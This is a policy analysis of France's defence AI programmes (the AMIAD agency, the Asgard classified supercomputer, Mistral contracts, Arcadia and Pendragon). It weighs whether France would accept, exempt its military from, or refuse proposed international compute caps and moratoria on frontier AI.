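# French military AI and the prospect of France accepting limits on frontier AI

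## What a limit on frontier AI would ask of France

In 2024 the French defence ministry created an agency, AMIAD (Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense), that brought together much of the country's military work on artificial intelligence. The ministry has since built a classified supercomputer, Asgard, at Mont-Valérien, just west of Paris, and it buys AI models from the French company Mistral. A growing number of researchers, campaigners and AI company employees have asked governments to agree on an international limit on the most capable AI systems. Such a limit could conflict with the ministry's plans. France might then refuse it, or accept it only with a military exemption, a clause that excludes defence activities wholly or in part. France has made no known statement refusing a limit on defence grounds, so a forecast of what it would do must rest mostly on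 what the ministry needs, what the law already allows it and what French diplomats have signed.

The systems at issue are frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or summarise a document. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. An army that wants help with intercepted radio traffic could train a model from scratch, but it would be far cheaper to fine-tune an existing one on old transcripts or run it as it is.

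Most proposed limits use training compute as their yardstick, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word fragment in the training data. By this rule a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹, a thousand times less. For scale, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 first among them, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit.

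### From risk reports to a moratorium

The "limits" people propose for frontier AI vary widely in strictness. The least strict would require developers to publish an assessment of their models' risks. A stricter one would require them to submit each model to outside testers before release. A cap on training compute would be stricter still, and the strictest, a moratorium, would stop all frontier development for a time. Only the cap and the moratorium are restraint commitments, that is, binding promises by a state not to train AI above an agreed limit or let others do so on its territory.

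In practice, the proposals are combined. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed five principles for legislation at the end of November 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general pacing of the frontier.

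The lighter duties, risk assessment and testing before release, would barely affect a defence ministry. If it buys its models, the supplier would have to assess the risks, and testing would only delay the arrival of new models. Both duties would be harder to meet if the ministry trained models itself, since it could hardly publish a frank risk report on a classified system. But a rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would not cover one that never leaves a military network.

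A compute cap would affect military AI because training uses the same kind of computation whether the purpose is civilian or military. If the treaty binds states as well as companies, the cap would cover the ministry's own training runs. It would cover Mistral's runs in either case, so the armed forces would have to rely on existing models or small new ones. Parties would also want to verify that the others comply, which could mean inspections at any large computing site.

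Some proposed agreements would let only a shared international laboratory develop models above a compute cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of treaty proposals, describes two of these. Bilge's proposal would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, while Miotti and Wasil's would reserve models above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. France would then depend on an institution it shares with other states for the most capable models, and it is unclear whether such an institution would serve any country's armed forces.

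A moratorium that extends to deployment and sale would have the widest effect, because even a ministry that trains no models would be unable to buy the systems it covers.

### The 2025 draft agreement

The treaty draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more detailed, with fifteen articles and commentary. It aims to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead, and other states would join them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they call their own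 numbers best guesses. Their draft is among the strictest proposals, so a military programme that could comply with it could probably comply with most others.

Under Article IV, each party agrees not to conduct training above 10²⁴ FLOP or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP requires an advance report with all the training code and data, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10²² FLOP are unrestricted.

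The table shows how quickly a computing site could reach each threshold, in terms of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Scher and colleagues give the times for 10²² and 10²⁴, assuming the chips work at half their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The times for 10²³ follow from the same calculation.

| Training compute | What the draft forbids or requires above it | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
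|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Report and approval | 7 days | 3 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 73 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 12 days |

The treaty counts fine-tuning, and any other process that changes a model's parameters, as training. Prompting (giving a finished model better instructions) does not count. Every model that predates the treaty is subject to the lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens of military documents would not have to be reported, but fine-tuning on 200 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP and break the treaty. An army could therefore still make modest adaptations to existing models, and could run inference at sites that accept monitoring.

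The draft would mainly restrict new models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. A French supplier could not lawfully train a successor on that scale. The cap might also tighten later. Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, but they also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft therefore lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately where delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it.

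Article V requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared facility open to inspection. Any significant military supercomputer would far exceed that threshold. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must find and consolidate its clusters and submit a register of their locations, the type and number of chips, serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the register every 90 days.

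The draft contains no military exemption, and Article IV binds the state itself. The technical body may authorise larger runs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The list is open-ended, so a defence project could in theory qualify if the head of the technical body deemed it safe and neither Washington nor Beijing objected. Armed forces would face gentler inspection, since Article VII provides for more automated checks at sensitive facilities and less physical access for foreign inspectors. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but insist that someone must still verify that their sites do no prohibited work. They also worry that unequal treatment could look unfair and weaken the agreement.

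From the French point of view, even this concession leaves a gap, because it covers only how inspectors check a site's use of its chips. The approval rule for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP protects classified data against copying but has no softer version for military sites. Read literally, the rule would require a Chinese official on site to sign off on a mid-sized run on a French military machine. That is hard to reconcile with what French officials mean by "sovereign AI", which is AI that the state can build, run and alter without another state's permission.

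France would also have little say over the rules. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which can amend the treaty without the consent of other parties. The paper leaves further seats to negotiation and expects the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including France, to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

If France refused to join, parties to the agreement would by default block sales of AI chips to it. Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, so France would struggle to replace its machines. Article XII also allows cyber and military action, as a last resort, against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. If France joined and later wanted to withdraw, it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, give up or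 disable all its large clusters.

A compute cap would not necessarily require any of this. A cap set well above what the ministry or its suppliers plan to use for training would place no burden on French defence for now, apart from any inspection that came with it.

### The calls of 2026

The best-known proposal of 2026 is much less demanding. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the count had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They asked Washington to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. They wanted the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate one, arguing that the world lacks the tools and that no company or country wants to hold back alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed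 the statement, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

France would give up nothing by supporting that request. It might have to give something up by supporting the tools, because a binding cap would need methods that let states check each other's data centres. A defence ministry might prefer to settle early which sites those methods apply to.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of rival developers xAI and OpenAI, publicly backed him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

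On 29 September, civil society groups called on governments to impose an immediate global moratorium on the development, financing and sale of frontier AI and to begin negotiating a binding agreement. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) contains the statement. More than 60 organisations and experts support it, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The moratorium would last until governments and companies had met five conditions, including independent certification of models before release and a ban on systems that nobody can reliably control.

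The signatories set no compute threshold. They use "frontier AI" to mean advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, and somebody would have to decide which of a defence ministry's models fit that description. They also count the acceleration of weapons systems among the harms AI is already causing, so they would presumably resist a military exemption. A separate petition, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), asks EU member states, including France, to work towards a temporary pause until there is a draft global treaty.

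No binding international limit is on offer yet, as far as the public record shows. World leaders at the UN in September called for pacing and coordination. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) but argued that the situation requires practical solutions. White reported that month in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers were struggling to find consensus. Euronews' *OpenAI et Anthropic plaident pour freiner l’IA superintelligente* (2026) reported that on 1 December OpenAI was still asking for limits on how powerful superintelligent AI may become, and Anthropic for safety measures to set the pace of development.

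### Accept, exempt or refuse

If France is asked to sign a text limiting frontier AI, it can accept it, accept it with a military exemption, or refuse it. Its answer may well depend on the text. A government that refused the 2025 draft could still sign one that requires models to be tested before release.

Plain acceptance would put the armed forces under the same cap as everyone else. The best evidence of such acceptance would be French support for wording that expressly covers state and military programmes. Diplomatic texts such as the Call for Control of September 2026 and the Paris Call are relevant only to the extent that they cover those programmes, since a general declaration requires nothing of a defence ministry. Ministry plans would also be evidence. If AMIAD mostly runs and fine-tunes models that others have trained, even a fairly low cap would not affect much of its present work.

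An exemption is more likely if France tends to keep defence outside common rules on AI, or if the ministry plans to train large models on its own machines. But exempting only the ministry's own activities would help it little if its models come from a civilian company still bound by the cap. France would have to extend the exemption to its suppliers, and other governments might see that as little different from refusing the cap.

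The claim that France would refuse a limit on defence grounds should need stronger evidence. That would mean a statement to that effect from a minister or negotiator, or proof that the armed forces depend on each new generation of frontier models and could not get them under any exemption that other states would tolerate. France also has a commercial interest in Mistral, and a refusal for the company's sake would look much the same from outside. French officials might even cite defence because it sounds more respectable. Telling the two motives apart would require knowing whether the defence ministry had asked for the refusal.

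## AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency

Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced AMIAD on 8 March 2024 to students at the École polytechnique, a military engineering school. In the speech, published as *Ordre du jour* (Lecornu, 2024), he likened the agency to the atomic energy commission that Charles de Gaulle founded in 1945 to start France's policy of nuclear deterrence, and said it would let France master AI without depending on other powers.

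Decree 2024-376 of 23 April 2024 created the agency, which began on 1 May and answers directly to the minister. The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024) set out its internal rules on 4 September. Under these rules, the director signs defence contracts and acts as the ministry's technical authority on defence AI. He reports to a committee, chaired by the minister, that sets the ministry's AI strategy. Its permanent members include the chief of the defence staff and the head of the DGA (Direction générale de l'armement), which buys the armed forces' weapons. A treaty that threatened the ministry's AI plans would presumably come before the same people.

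AMIAD would not negotiate such a treaty itself, but it would probably advise those who did. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told the National Assembly's defence committee on 29 January 2025 that the armed forces ministry and other ministries consult the agency on regulation. The agency tells them what seems technically coherent, but the negotiations take place elsewhere (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025).

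AMIAD's headquarters and most of its engineers are at Bruz, near Rennes in Brittany, on a DGA site that specialises in information systems. A research group works at the École polytechnique, and the agency also has a small office at Balard in Paris. The researchers publish their work where security allows.

### Staff and money

AMIAD started with about fifty experts from existing ministry teams and had 105 staff by January 2025. *L'IA enjeux de défense*, an early 2025 press kit from the Ministère des Armées, gives a target of 300 by the end of 2026, with 250 in technical roles and 50 in research. It is unclear whether the agency has reached that target. Rondepierre, who came from Google DeepMind, told the deputies that he could not match private salaries and expected many of his recruits to leave for industry eventually. He also wanted about thirty of the 300 to be serving military personnel,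 who would return to their units knowing what AI can do.

The ministry plans to spend more than €2 billion on defence AI by 2030. Spread evenly from 2024 to 2030, €2 billion is about €290 million a year, or less than 1% of the ministry's 2023 budget of €43.9 billion. AMIAD does not control all of this money. Rondepierre said that a good deal of the €1.8 billion the minister had announced stayed with the DGA, which runs many of the programmes that use AI, including a future autonomous combat aircraft. Neither he nor Lecornu gave a yearly budget for the agency.

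Rondepierre told the committee that he had enough money and people for his mission, but conceded that France does not operate on the same scale as the United States or China. A budget of this size would be much better suited to adapting models than to trying to compete with frontier developers.

### What AMIAD builds and what it buys

The September 2024 rules make the technical staff responsible for producing AI services or having others produce them. Rondepierre said he has no reason to use his own engineers if a company can supply a good enough product on time and at the right price. He added joint development as a third option, because much of the ministry's data is confidential and cannot simply be handed to a contractor.

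Most of the products that AMIAD has developed alone or with other parts of the ministry are narrow. DEMAIA picks out enemy vehicles in the video from an armoured vehicle's sights and alerts the crew. OASIS, a demonstrator built with the DGA, detects drones by their radio signals and jams them selectively. For PROTEUS, a 20 mm anti-aircraft gun, the agency is working with the army's technical section on software that predicts where a drone will be and shows the gunner where to aim. None of these tasks requires a general-purpose model, because the software has to recognise a few kinds of object or signal, quickly and on the computer the vehicle or gun carries.

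The ministry gets its general-purpose models from Mistral. AMIAD leads a three-year framework agreement, notified in December 2025, that gives the armed forces access to the company's models and assistants, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. AMIAD and Mistral also do joint research on robotics, automation, embedded systems and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). Older suppliers provide other AI to the forces. Airbus has a contract with the DGA covering the information systems it has already delivered, and AMIAD is collaborating on it, according to Janes.

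A compute cap would probably not affect the agency's own gun sights and drone detectors, since these should take far less computing power to train than a frontier model. It would affect the AI that the ministry gets from Mistral.

### Rondepierre's evidence to the National Assembly

The January 2025 hearing is the fullest public account of how the agency's director, Rondepierre, thinks. He sorted the ministry's needs into three groups. "Organic" AI helps run the ministry, in areas such as finance and personnel. AI for operations helps staff make sense of intelligence and logistics when they have some time to think. Embedded AI works in real time inside missiles, aircraft and other critical systems. Large general-purpose models have an obvious use in the office and at headquarters, but they are much harder to fit into a missile. Rondepierre also noted that energy can be scarce in the field,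 so the agency tries to do as much as it can with as few resources as possible.

He assumed that everything people can imagine doing with AI will happen, and that adversaries may have fewer ethical qualms about it. France therefore has to study even technologies it does not develop. This reasoning could be used against any commitment to restraint that rivals might evade, but it has less force against one that France could verify.

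Rondepierre was more modest than Lecornu about sovereignty. He said the agency still relied on partners and on technology controlled by foreign private companies, and that a first aim was to become able to act alone. He gave the example of a future in which AI models are no longer available as open source, by which he meant open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. A strict compute cap would partly create this situation, because no new open-weight models above the cap would be released. The agency could keep the ones it had already downloaded, but the cap would also stop it from training a replacement on the same scale.

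Rondepierre's other example was nuclear deterrence, where he thought the state must have its own AI capability. Foreign inspection would be most sensitive here. But he did not say what kind of AI the deterrent uses, and nothing in his evidence suggests that it needs a frontier model.

Rondepierre said that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on the graphics processors used for AI, and that the ministry had to buy them through its partners. He said retraining a large language model for defence in a reasonable time would take the ministry's whole computer. Asgard has since come into service and trains models on classified data, according to the Ministère des Armées' press note *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026). In early 2025, at least, Rondepierre spoke of retraining a large model as something he might have to do one day, not as the agency's main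 work.

Geneviève Darrieussecq, a deputy, asked Rondepierre whether international regulation was conceivable. He answered that he personally was not sure more regulation was needed. He argued that AI spreads easily because anyone can run powerful algorithms on a personal computer, whereas a nuclear programme first requires mastering a complex technology. He thought that any regulation would apply to uses of AI, as the EU's AI Act does in the civilian sphere.

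A compute cap regulates the training of models whatever their use, so this answer suggests Rondepierre would be sceptical of one. But his argument about proliferation is strongest for small models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and he had to buy from the dominant supplier.

He also called it an illusion that the technologies his agency works on are escaping human control, arguing that the engineers who build a system know exactly what effects it has. Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on nearly the opposite premise, that nobody can confidently predict what a large model will be able to do. The two claims may be about different kinds of systems. Rondepierre was talking about military systems such as drones, and an engineer can test a drone's aiming software far more thoroughly than a general-purpose model.

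Rondepierre's answers are decent evidence of what AMIAD would have advised at the time, but weak evidence of what the French government would do. He stressed that international questions were beyond his remit, he was speaking some eighteen months before the 2026 proposals, and nobody asked him about a cap on frontier training.

### Arcadia

Arcadia is a planned command system for the French armed forces. It combines data from across the battlefield into a single picture so that commanders can understand what is happening and decide faster. France presents it as an alternative to Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that NATO began using in 2025. Mistral, Thales, Safran and Airbus have helped to develop Arcadia (Rommen 2026, *NATO drills*).

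The general staff will use Arcadia, but it is unclear how much of it AMIAD is building. Arcadia follows Artemis, a ministry project for processing masses of data, which Rondepierre conceived in 2015. He told the deputies that Artemis had probably come before the technology was ready.

It is also unclear which models Arcadia will run. Mistral's involvement suggests a language model, perhaps to summarise reports or answer an officer's questions. Spotting vehicles in drone footage requires image recognition, and much of the rest is conventional software that moves data around. C4ISRNET's *France readies AI powered combat data management similar to US Maven* (2026) quotes a French corps commander, Desmeulles, who expects the forces to have a distributed system based on "highly advanced artificial intelligence". He stressed data at least as much, calling it the ammunition of the command post.

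Arcadia links command posts to servers in the field through a mesh network, so the system keeps working if an enemy knocks out part of it. Its models have to be small enough to run on those servers, and even the 2025 draft treaty permits running them (inference). A server with fewer than 16 H100 chips also would not have to be declared under that draft, unless inspectors counted the linked servers as a single cluster.

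The army tested Arcadia in Romania and France, then planned a further trial at a NATO exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. The ministry showed it to the press on 29 September, but it will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026). Companies were still competing for the work in October. Thales had built a contender in five months and planned to bid for every layer of the system, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026).

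France has struggled to interest its neighbours. It has so far failed to win EU funding for Arcadia because the project looked too French, according to La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026). The winning projects each brought together about ten companies from several countries. German officials worry that they would swap dependence on an American supplier for dependence on French ones, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*.

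French leaders defend Arcadia mainly on grounds of independence. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reports the chief of the defence staff as saying that France could rely on neither China nor the United States to master its data. This argument is about who controls the system and does not require the most capable model in the world. It would be compatible with a cap that bound American companies as tightly as it bound Mistral, but not with a treaty that let Washington and Beijing approve French training runs.

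### Pendragon

Pendragon is the programme that AMIAD most clearly leads. It aims to create the French army's first autonomous robotic unit, with 75 drones and ground robots that coordinate to reach a military objective. About 60 would be drones for reconnaissance and strikes. The 10 to 15 ground robots would carry supplies, and some would carry machine guns or missiles. A small group of soldiers would direct them all through a command program, according to ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, which relays a report in the magazine Le Point.

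Trials with a hydrogen-powered ground robot began on 14 January 2026 at the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military camp, and the first unit is due in 2027, as Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV* (2026) reports. In June, the ministry invited journalists to Bruz to watch demonstrations of automated identification and firing, the pursuit of a drone, and acoustic detection. The military spending plan already lists the project, Pendragon, as the source of the army's first robotic capabilities, according to an amendment to the plan's 2026 update, published by the Assemblée nationale.

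According to the OECD's *French Army Develops Autonomous AI Combat Robots, Raising Future Risks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, the AI steers the machines and coordinates their movements, but only humans decide to fire. That seems to conflict with a demonstration of automated firing. Rondepierre said that when jamming cuts the radio link to a drone, nobody can approve the strike at the last moment, so a commander may instead set the conditions for firing in advance. His evidence suggests the ministry might reconcile the two by counting the choice of conditions as the human decision, even though the machine applies them.

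Pendragon mainly needs software for navigation, perception and coordination. One way to produce it is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Rondepierre described this method for autonomous air combat, and it may also work for ground robots. Thierry (2026), who interviewed AMIAD's technical deputy director, reports in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* that Mistral's technology also has a role in running the unit. A language model might turn a commander's instructions into tasks for each robot. If so, Pendragon would depend partly on a general-purpose model, though probably one small enough to run near the front.

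A limit on frontier AI would therefore be an indirect way to restrain a unit like Pendragon. The civil society groups that called for a moratorium would probably object to Pendragon more than to anything else AMIAD does, but a compute cap could have almost no effect on it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could stop the unit without limiting compute.

### Intelligence and documents

Analysing intelligence and handling documents are less spectacular uses of AI, but they matter more here because general-purpose models are good at them. In early 2025 the ministry counted more than 400 uses of AI, from ideas to systems in service. The examples in its press kit include analysing satellite images and sorting underwater sounds so that the navy's acoustic analysts can concentrate on the important ones. Specialised models can do both jobs. AMIAD has also supplied the military cyber command with tools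 that detect faked videos and foreign influence campaigns and help to prepare a response. Rondepierre said some were already operational in 2024, but would not give details in public.

The agency delivered a text chatbot for the ministry in 2024. A broader platform, GenIAl.intradef, followed for the everyday work of ministry staff. The Ministère des Armées says the data and AI centre of its administrative secretariat developed the platform, and that AMIAD was among the services that helped put it into operation. Mistral's models now help to draft arms contracts and plan naval missions, according to Thierry.

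Here the ministry does stand to gain from each new generation of language models, which would plausibly improve all of this work. But a chatbot that drafts contracts would keep working if a compute cap halted progress. A moratorium on sales could be more of a problem if it covered models already under contract.

### The robotics laboratory

On 18 February 2026, AMIAD and the engineering school ENSTA agreed to create a joint laboratory called LARIAD for research on AI in robots and drones. AMIAD's researchers will share technology and resources with ENSTA's computer science and systems engineering unit, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées* (2026). The announcement does not cover particular models or computing needs. Given its subject, the research could eventually feed into Pendragon and would probably share its emphasis on models that fit inside a machine.

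### The international centre in Rennes

On 12 November 2026 the ministry announced an International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID), which should open in Rennes in summer 2027. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026) reports that it will have at least 34 civilian and military staff, 17 of them French. The centre will develop common methods for evaluating military AI, so that allies can understand the limits of one another's systems and use them together. It will not build AI itself, and AMIAD will continue to do so for the French forces.

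France wanted a NATO centre of excellence, but NATO has frozen the creation of new ones. France decided to go ahead anyway and seek accreditation later. Six allied countries have expressed interest but have not committed. The organisers planned a conference of 22 nations in Rennes for 19 and 20 November to discuss how to run the centre. Membership is meant to be settled at a meeting in March 2027.

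The plan shows that France will discuss testing military AI with other governments, at least friendly ones. That could help with an agreement that requires models to be tested before use, since the allies would already have shared methods and some practice applying them to defence systems. It would help much less with a compute cap, because inspectors would check chips and training runs, while the Rennes centre will look at how finished systems behave. A cap would also have to include China, and France has so far designed the centre for its allies.

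## The classified supercomputer and what it can train

A compute cap would affect AMIAD's own work mainly through Asgard, the machine the agency uses to train models on secret data. The name is a French acronym for "sovereign architecture for generating artificial intelligence for research and defence", according to the Assemblée nationale record of the January 2025 hearing. The ministry's announcements do not give the number of chips, so outsiders cannot say exactly what Asgard could train, but a rough estimate is enough to show which of the proposed limits would restrict it.

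### The contract

Lecornu announced the plan at the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2024. He would not say how powerful the machine would be, as Ruitenberg reported in *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024). On 24 October the ministry announced it had given the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, and Orange, the French telecoms company. It promised delivery to Mont-Valérien in autumn 2025 and full operation by the end of that year, and called the machine the most powerful classified supercomputer for AI in Europe (Ministère des Armées, 2024). The inauguration took place on 4 September 2025, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025).

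Rondepierre described Asgard as a "secret"-level capacity in the Ministère des Armées interview *Bertrand Rondepierre*. Secret is the lower of France's two main classification levels, so the most sensitive material may need another system.

According to the press release, the machine will serve the armed forces and defence companies. In June, Lecornu had also promised computing time to the higher education ministry and other departments, and said he would share capacity with civilians as the atomic energy commission did in the 1960s. Under either plan, AMIAD has to share the machine, and a long training run would leave less computing time for other users.

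### Why secret data needs its own machine

If an army rented computing power from a cloud provider, as a civilian company can, to process intercepted messages, the provider's staff or anyone who broke into its network might read them. Language models can also memorise passages from their training data, so a model trained on intelligence reports needs as much protection as the reports. Lecornu called it "unthinkable" to run AI on potentially classified material in a network that is not completely secure. Asgard has no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearance maintain it.

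The classified computers the ministry could already use were poorly suited to training large models. A shared defence computing centre south of Paris has served partners with classified work since 2022. It has 768 ordinary processors and performs about 2 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, according to *CCMD*, a page from the French atomic energy commission (CEA). One or two modern AI chips can do roughly the same in the less precise arithmetic that suits AI. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take decades at the centre.

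Because Asgard is isolated, someone has to carry every open-weight model in before AMIAD can fine-tune it, and then carry the result out to the units that will use it. In September 2026 the DGA awarded Airbus a 25-year contract for gateways that link secret and unclassified military networks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Airbus wins 25-year contract to build cyber gateways for France's armed forces*). These gateways might make the transfers easier, though it is unclear whether Asgard will use them.

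The data may be harder to assemble than the hardware. In the hearing reproduced in Theatrum Belli's *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025), Rondepierre told deputies that the ministry still handles secrets much as it once handled paper in safes. Intelligence, tactical and logistics data are stored separately under different classifications. He said that finding ways to combine them was his main challenge for 2025. Until AMIAD can do that, it might not have enough data to train a single model large enough to make full use of a large machine.

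The supercomputer seems more likely to be used for many smaller jobs. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* predicts that the forces will use recent recordings from the field to retrain models that recognise targets, identify radar emitters and detect drones. The article gives no source for its technical description of the machine, but these uses fit what AMIAD builds.

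### The dispute over the supplier

Bull, the supercomputer business of the French company Atos, lost the contract to HPE and Orange. The choice was contentious before the ministry announced it. On 14 October 2024 a deputy told Lecornu that the contract was one of his two worries about the defence budget, according to Theatrum Belli's *Audition du ministre des armées et des anciens combattants* (2024).

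In early November Hervé de Lépinau, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement National, asked the government whether it would give up entrusting defence AI to a foreign company. Marc Ferracci, the industry minister, spoke only about the rescue of Atos, which was in serious difficulty because of its debts, and about the state's right to oversee its strategic assets. De Lépinau complained that Ferracci had not answered the point about Hewlett-Packard (Assemblée nationale, *Groupe Atos*). The following April Édouard Bénard, from the communist-led group, wrote in a question to the government that the choice of Hewlett-Packard raised doubts about the coherence of France's digital independence strategy (Assemblée nationale, *Rôle de l'État dans la sécurisation d'Atos*).

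The ministry did not explain the choice in its announcement. It may have judged HPE's bid better, or it may have been reluctant to rely on a company in such poor financial health. The state has since bought Bull outright, completing the purchase on 31 March 2026 in a deal that valued the company at up to €404 million, according to AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026). A successor to Asgard could therefore come from a state-owned builder.

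### What American hardware does to sovereignty

Choosing Bull would have changed who assembled the machine, but probably not whose AI chips it used. Bull's flagship military computer, EXA1-HE, simulates nuclear weapons for the atomic energy commission (CEA) and runs on Nvidia chips, according to insideHPC's *Eviden Delivers 104 PFLOPS Nvidia-Powered EXA1 HE Supercomputer for CEA* (2024). (Eviden was the Atos brand that included Bull.) Bull's recent civilian contracts use chips from AMD, another American company. They include Lumi-AI, a €387.8 million machine in Finland (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*), and Alice Recoque, a very large European system. Alice Recoque will also have a processor from the European designer SiPearl, according to the CEA, but AMD will supply the accelerators, the chips that do most of the AI arithmetic.

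Asgard almost certainly uses Nvidia's processors, since Rondepierre told the deputies that the ministry has to buy them through its partners. How far this undermines the claim of sovereignty depends on what sovereignty is meant to cover. France can run the machine and alter the models on it without American permission, and American officials have no access to the data. American companies cannot remotely switch off chips that have no outside connection, and French staff can keep training models for as long as the hardware lasts.

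But France cannot build a replacement alone. Rondepierre said in the ministry's interview that wanting to produce everything is unrealistic, and that sovereignty means mastering existing technologies well enough to do the work if France lost access to them. This standard is sensible for software, because a skilled team can rewrite a program, but much less convincing for advanced chips, which France has no factory to make.

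Rondepierre also warned the deputies that the machine would be obsolete within a few years and that the ministry had to plan for its replacement. France's independence in computing therefore lasts about one generation of hardware before it needs American chips again. The 2025 draft treaty would block chip sales to countries that stayed out. If France refused to join such a treaty, it could keep using Asgard, but its position would worsen every year as its rivals' machines improved. This reliance on American hardware is a reason to expect France to seek an exemption before it considers an outright refusal.

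The ministry seems to be aware of the problem. Along with the contract, it announced an industrial plan for future defence supercomputers, which could include research on new architectures. The DGA leads the plan, and the other participants include the foreign intelligence service, AMIAD and the atomic energy commission's nuclear weapons division. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* (2026) calls technological dependence on the United States a central issue for the forces' freedom of action. But the plan as announced would not give France its own AI chips soon.

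### How many chips Asgard might have

The computing that a machine can put into a training run is:

training compute = accelerators × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Chips sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. If HPE delivered the next generation of chips instead, Asgard would be roughly twice as fast with the same number of chips.

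The number of accelerators is unknown, but the defence budget gives a loose ceiling. The ministry set aside €300 million for defence AI in 2025, according to Ministère des Armées' *Le budget des armées conforme à la loi de programmation militaire 2024-2030* (2024). At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for each H100, that would have bought about 10,000 if spent on nothing else. The real number is very probably well below that, since the money also pays for staff, software and other projects, although the ministry could have spread the machine's cost over several years' budgets.

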